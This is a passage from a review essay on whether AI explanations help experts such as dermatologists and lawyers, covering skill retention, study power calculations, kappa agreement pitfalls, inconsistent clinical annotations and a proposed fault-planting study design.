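A physician can accept a bare answer without looking closely at the case. To make use of a reason, she has to find the feature it mentions, decide whether it supports the diagnosis and compare it with her own view. This is much the same work that builds skill without AI, so explanations might keep her in practice. (Experts who correct a model might benefit in a similar way from putting their knowledge into words, but the correction studies didn't test for this.)

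Some evidence suggests that people keep more skill when they have to think. According to He and colleagues, the losses in the arithmetic and reading experiments were concentrated among people who got complete solutions from the AI. Trattner describes a study of school mathematics in which a chatbot lowered pupils' later unaided scores, while a version designed to guide them largely avoided the harm. Unlike guidance that withholds the answer, most explanations in the expert studies accompany it, so a physician can accept the answer and ignore the explanation.

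The type of explanation may affect what people learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations of why the AI's choice differs from the one a person is likely to make. For a patient with a bad knee, the explanation might be why swimming is better than the running programme most people would pick. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved later independent decisions more than ordinary ones, which only justify the AI's choice. The task was recommending exercise, and the test followed immediately, so the result may not hold for specialists or over months.

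Busy experts may not read the explanations. Some clinicians in the trust studies said they skipped them. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, doctors who had prescribed for sepsis with AI advice rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. The low ratings suggest that doctors would not make time for explanations on a crowded ward, though they don't prove that doctors in the study failed to read them. The trainees in the lung cancer experiments had a good reason to pay attention, since the top 3% won a cash prize.

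There is little evidence either way on whether explanations help experts learn. Only Ellenrieder and colleagues compared specialists' learning with and without explanations. The trainees studied by He and colleagues learned from AI even when it listed no features. Nobody appears to have followed practising experts for months, some with explanations and some without, and then tested them on new cases without AI. The patent trial could have done this by adding a group whose drafting tool also gave reasons for its suggestions.

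## How far the studies' designs support their findings

An experiment can show that explanations help physicians only if its participants resemble the physicians who would use the system, its comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, some of the system's advice is wrong, and it has enough participants to detect a benefit. Few experiments meet all four conditions, partly because experts are scarce and meeting one condition often makes another harder to meet.

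### Who takes part

Researchers can easily recruit enough participants when they don't need experts. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested explanations of credit-limit decisions. The researchers calculated beforehand that they needed 318 participants and recruited 320 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They paid each $6.10, less than $2,000 in total. But 81% of the participants were less than moderately familiar with how people apply for a credit limit. The predictive policing study *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) also used lay users for an experiment that needed about 179 people.

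Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 69.1% were aimed only at lay users and 6.4% only at domain experts. In 88.2% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. About two thirds drew at least one conclusion about "users" or "people" in general, though this count is strict because a single sentence in the present tense could put a paper in this group.

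Results from lay people may not hold for experts. In the dermatology experiment that tested both, written explanations helped the public most and primary care physicians least.

Students and trainees are closer to the experts, but how well they can stand in for them depends on the task. When Mumford and colleagues had law students match judgments to a legal model, those who had studied human rights law agreed with one another about as well (a kappa of 0.597) as those who had not (0.583). The gap was larger on a task that required professional judgment. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, five emergency specialists and five residents looked for signs of a heart attack in the same heart tracings. The specialists had a kappa of 0.399, while the residents' agreement was barely better than chance (0.086). An explanation that made the residents more consistent might not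 do the same for the specialists.

### What changes besides the explanation

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the dermatologists always saw the software's explanations in the second round, with the images in the same order as in the first. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of the explanations from improvement through practice. The researchers cite evidence that physicians rarely recognise medical images they have seen before, which makes memory an unlikely cause. But the dermatologists could also have become used to the software or paid closer attention the second time.

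If half of the dermatologists had seen the reasons first, the effects of practice would have roughly cancelled out. But some of those dermatologists might have kept looking for the features the software had taught them even after the reasons were removed, which would have hidden part of the benefit. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires many more people.

### Enough wrong advice

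The melanoma software classified about 86.5% of images correctly, so a dermatologist who judged 16 images would have seen about two mistakes. The study used 48 images in total, of which six or seven were probably misclassified. Recruiting more dermatologists would show more precisely how people react to those few mistakes, but not how they react to other mistakes.

Only 11 of the 51 medical imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed considered whether clinicians might accept wrong advice. In a larger experiment that the review also mentions, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical scores made them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main analysis because people, not an AI system, had designed the explanations.

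Researchers can add mistakes to the AI's advice, but then clinicians' overall accuracy no longer reflects normal use. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so that a hospital can weight the two figures by its own system's error rate. This weighting assumes that clinicians react to mistakes the same way whether they are rare or common, but people who often see errors probably become more suspicious.

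### How many experts it takes

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false positive. Under this convention, a false positive counts as four times as serious as a missed effect, according to *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013). That weighting is questionable when the effect is a harm, such as physicians accepting wrong diagnoses because of an explanation.

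The number of participants depends on the standardised effect, d. When each person serves in both conditions, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. In the melanoma study, d was 0.29. The approximate number of people needed is:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² / d² = 7.85 / 0.0841 ≈ 93

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% power. With separate groups, and if the same standardised effect holds, the number in each group is:

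n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.0841 ≈ 187

The same standardised effect probably would not hold with separate groups, because researchers would have to divide the gain by the spread of people's scores, which also reflects how much dermatologists differ in skill. The published confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 11.5 points for scores and 9.7 for individual changes. The gain of 2.8 points is then only 0.24 standard deviations, and a study would need about 260 people in each group to detect it.

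The table gives the chance that a study with each expert in both conditions would detect an effect of 0.29.

| Experts | Power |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 9 | 12% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 25 | 29% |
| 76 | 70% |

The melanoma study had 76 participants. Its researchers did not calculate a sample size beforehand. They recruited as many dermatologists as they could and considered more than 25 enough for the statistical test to be valid. Among the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye-tracking device, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant. That comparison had a power of only 29%, so it could easily have missed a real effect and is very little evidence against the gain in the full sample.

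Ud Din and colleagues found a median of ten clinicians per study. With ten dermatologists, the melanoma study would have had 80% power only if the true gain were nearly ten points. Their result would have been significant only if the measured gain were about seven points or more, well over twice the gain among the study's 76 participants. Small studies with significant results therefore tend to overestimate the true effect, as Brysbaert (2019) explains in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*. If journals mainly publish significant results, these overestimates will be common in the literature.

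The 2.8-point gain may be an overestimate. If the true gain is closer to the 0.9 points in the same group's earlier study, and individual changes vary as much as before, a study would need about 900 dermatologists to detect it. Showing that an explanation makes no useful difference also takes a large sample. By Brysbaert's figures, researchers need 215 people, each tested in both conditions, to establish that an effect lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero.

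Having each expert judge more cases also raises power, because each score becomes more reliable, but experts tire. In a pilot for the melanoma study, participants reported fatigue when they had more than 20 images.

### What small panels can establish

Studies with only five psychologists, nine legal experts or ten clinicians can still show that a problem exists and why it arises. In the heart-failure study, for example, six of the 15 professionals misread the counterfactual table. If 40% of all such professionals would misread it, a panel of five would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.6⁵).

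Small panels are much worse at showing that a problem is absent or rare. If none of ten experts misreads a display, as many as 26% of experts in general could still misread it (0.74¹⁰ is about 5%). Interviewers often stop when new participants add no new ideas, a point called saturation, which is a reasonable sign that a list of objections is nearly complete. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies that Peters and Carman reviewed justified its sample size, by saturation or otherwise.

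### Reference answers when experts disagree

Every image in the melanoma study had a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. In many other tasks, the only reference is other experts' judgment, so researchers need to know how much those experts agree.

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be misleading if one answer is much more common than the other, for example if two lawyers judge whether explanations are adequate and both say that nearly all of them are.

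| | Balanced set | One-sided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say adequate | 45 | 90 |
| Only lawyer A says adequate | 5 | 5 |
| Only lawyer B says adequate | 5 | 5 |
| Both say inadequate | 45 | 0 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the balanced set, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the one-sided set, each lawyer says "adequate" 95% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5% of explanations by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). Their actual agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is just below zero.

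In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether a model's answers would have influenced their own decisions. Their ratings matched in 91.7% of cases, but kappa was −0.028 because nearly all the ratings were the same. A low kappa of this kind means that the cases offered almost no opportunity for the experts to show that they could tell good answers from bad ones, not that their views conflicted.

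The verbal labels for kappa are also unreliable. A value of 0.5 counts as "moderate" on the scale that Mumford and colleagues reproduce and as "weak" on another common scale. They add that the first scale was designed for two raters and two categories, although researchers often apply it to larger groups. It is safer to report kappa with the raw agreement and the frequency of each answer.

Disagreement between experts also affects systems trained on their judgments. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, had 11 intensive care consultants grade the severity of the same 60 cases on a five-point scale. The consultants' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.383. The researchers then trained one model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another source. The average kappa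 between pairs of models was 0.255. Some of that disagreement may come from training on so few cases, but a hospital could get a different system depending on which consultant's grades were used to train it.

Taking a majority vote of the consultants' grades consistently led to models that were worse than the best available. The researchers usually got better results by first leaving out consultants whose grades a model could not learn to reproduce. But this favours consistent graders even if they are wrong, because a model can easily imitate a consultant who makes the same mistake every time.

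Low agreement doesn't always mean that a case is difficult. Xu and colleagues' two human rights specialists agreed more about the relevant facts when the judges had been divided (average kappa 0.34) than when they had been unanimous (0.22), the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that later case law may have settled the questions that once divided the court.

### A study that would measure both benefits

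Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting the faults themselves, because they then know what is wrong with the model. Such a study could also measure whether rationale evaluation helps the expert, the system or both.

It could use a benefit rule for lawyers or a treatment guideline for physicians, as long as the conditions are explicit. The researchers would train several models with different faults. One might ignore a condition, another might apply the wrong age limit, and a third might rely on an irrelevant detail. A model without a planted fault would show how often experts report problems that don't exist. The study would then have four stages:

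1. The researchers randomly assign experts to see the model's answers only, its answers with explanations, or its answers with the results of condition-by-condition tests.
2. The experts decide a set of cases, some of which come with wrong advice.
3. They name any fault they have noticed and propose a correction.
4. Researchers who don't know which group an expert was in turn each correction into training data by a fixed procedure, retrain the model, and score it on unseen cases.

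Other experts should write the condition-by-condition tests without knowing which faults were planted. Otherwise, the results would show the third group what to look for.

The outcome for the experts is the accuracy of their own decisions, reported separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and where it is wrong. The outcome for the system is the change in its accuracy on unseen cases that depend on the faulty condition. The researchers should also check ordinary cases, in case a correction makes those worse. For comparison, they should retrain one version on extra data without any expert's correction. Each expert's retrained model should count as one observation, because counting thousands of test cases scored by the same model separately would make a trivial difference look certain.

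The two outcomes might favour different groups. Test results could show a lawyer that the model handles age badly, which would help in repairing it but not with an applicant whose case depends on contributions. An explanation might expose a mistake in one case without showing how widespread it is.

The study might not need hundreds of people, because the effect on finding a planted fault may be much larger than a small gain in diagnosis. If 30% of experts found the fault with explanations and 60% found it with test results, about 40 people per group would give 80% power to detect the difference. Allowing for comparisons between all three groups would raise the number needed to just over 50 per group. A study of this size could still miss a smaller effect on the experts' own decisions.

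The main practical obstacle is expert time. With 40 people in each group and three hours per person, the study would take 360 hours. The Liverpool experiment on predicting verdicts used more than that, but its participants were students, who are easier to recruit than practising experts. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* needed five clinicians to label 300 notes and reports that recruitment was very challenging because of the clinicians' workload. In the human rights study, evaluating ten cases cost thousands of euros. Even in the melanoma study, where each session took only 10 to 12 minutes, three of the 53 dermatologists in the online part did not finish the second session on time.

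Researchers could recruit fewer experts if each one examined several models, with a different kind of support each time. But an expert who has seen condition-by-condition results for one model may start checking every condition in the next, even when the screen shows only answers. Researchers would therefore have to either show these results last, which would bring back the problem of practice, or recruit separate groups.
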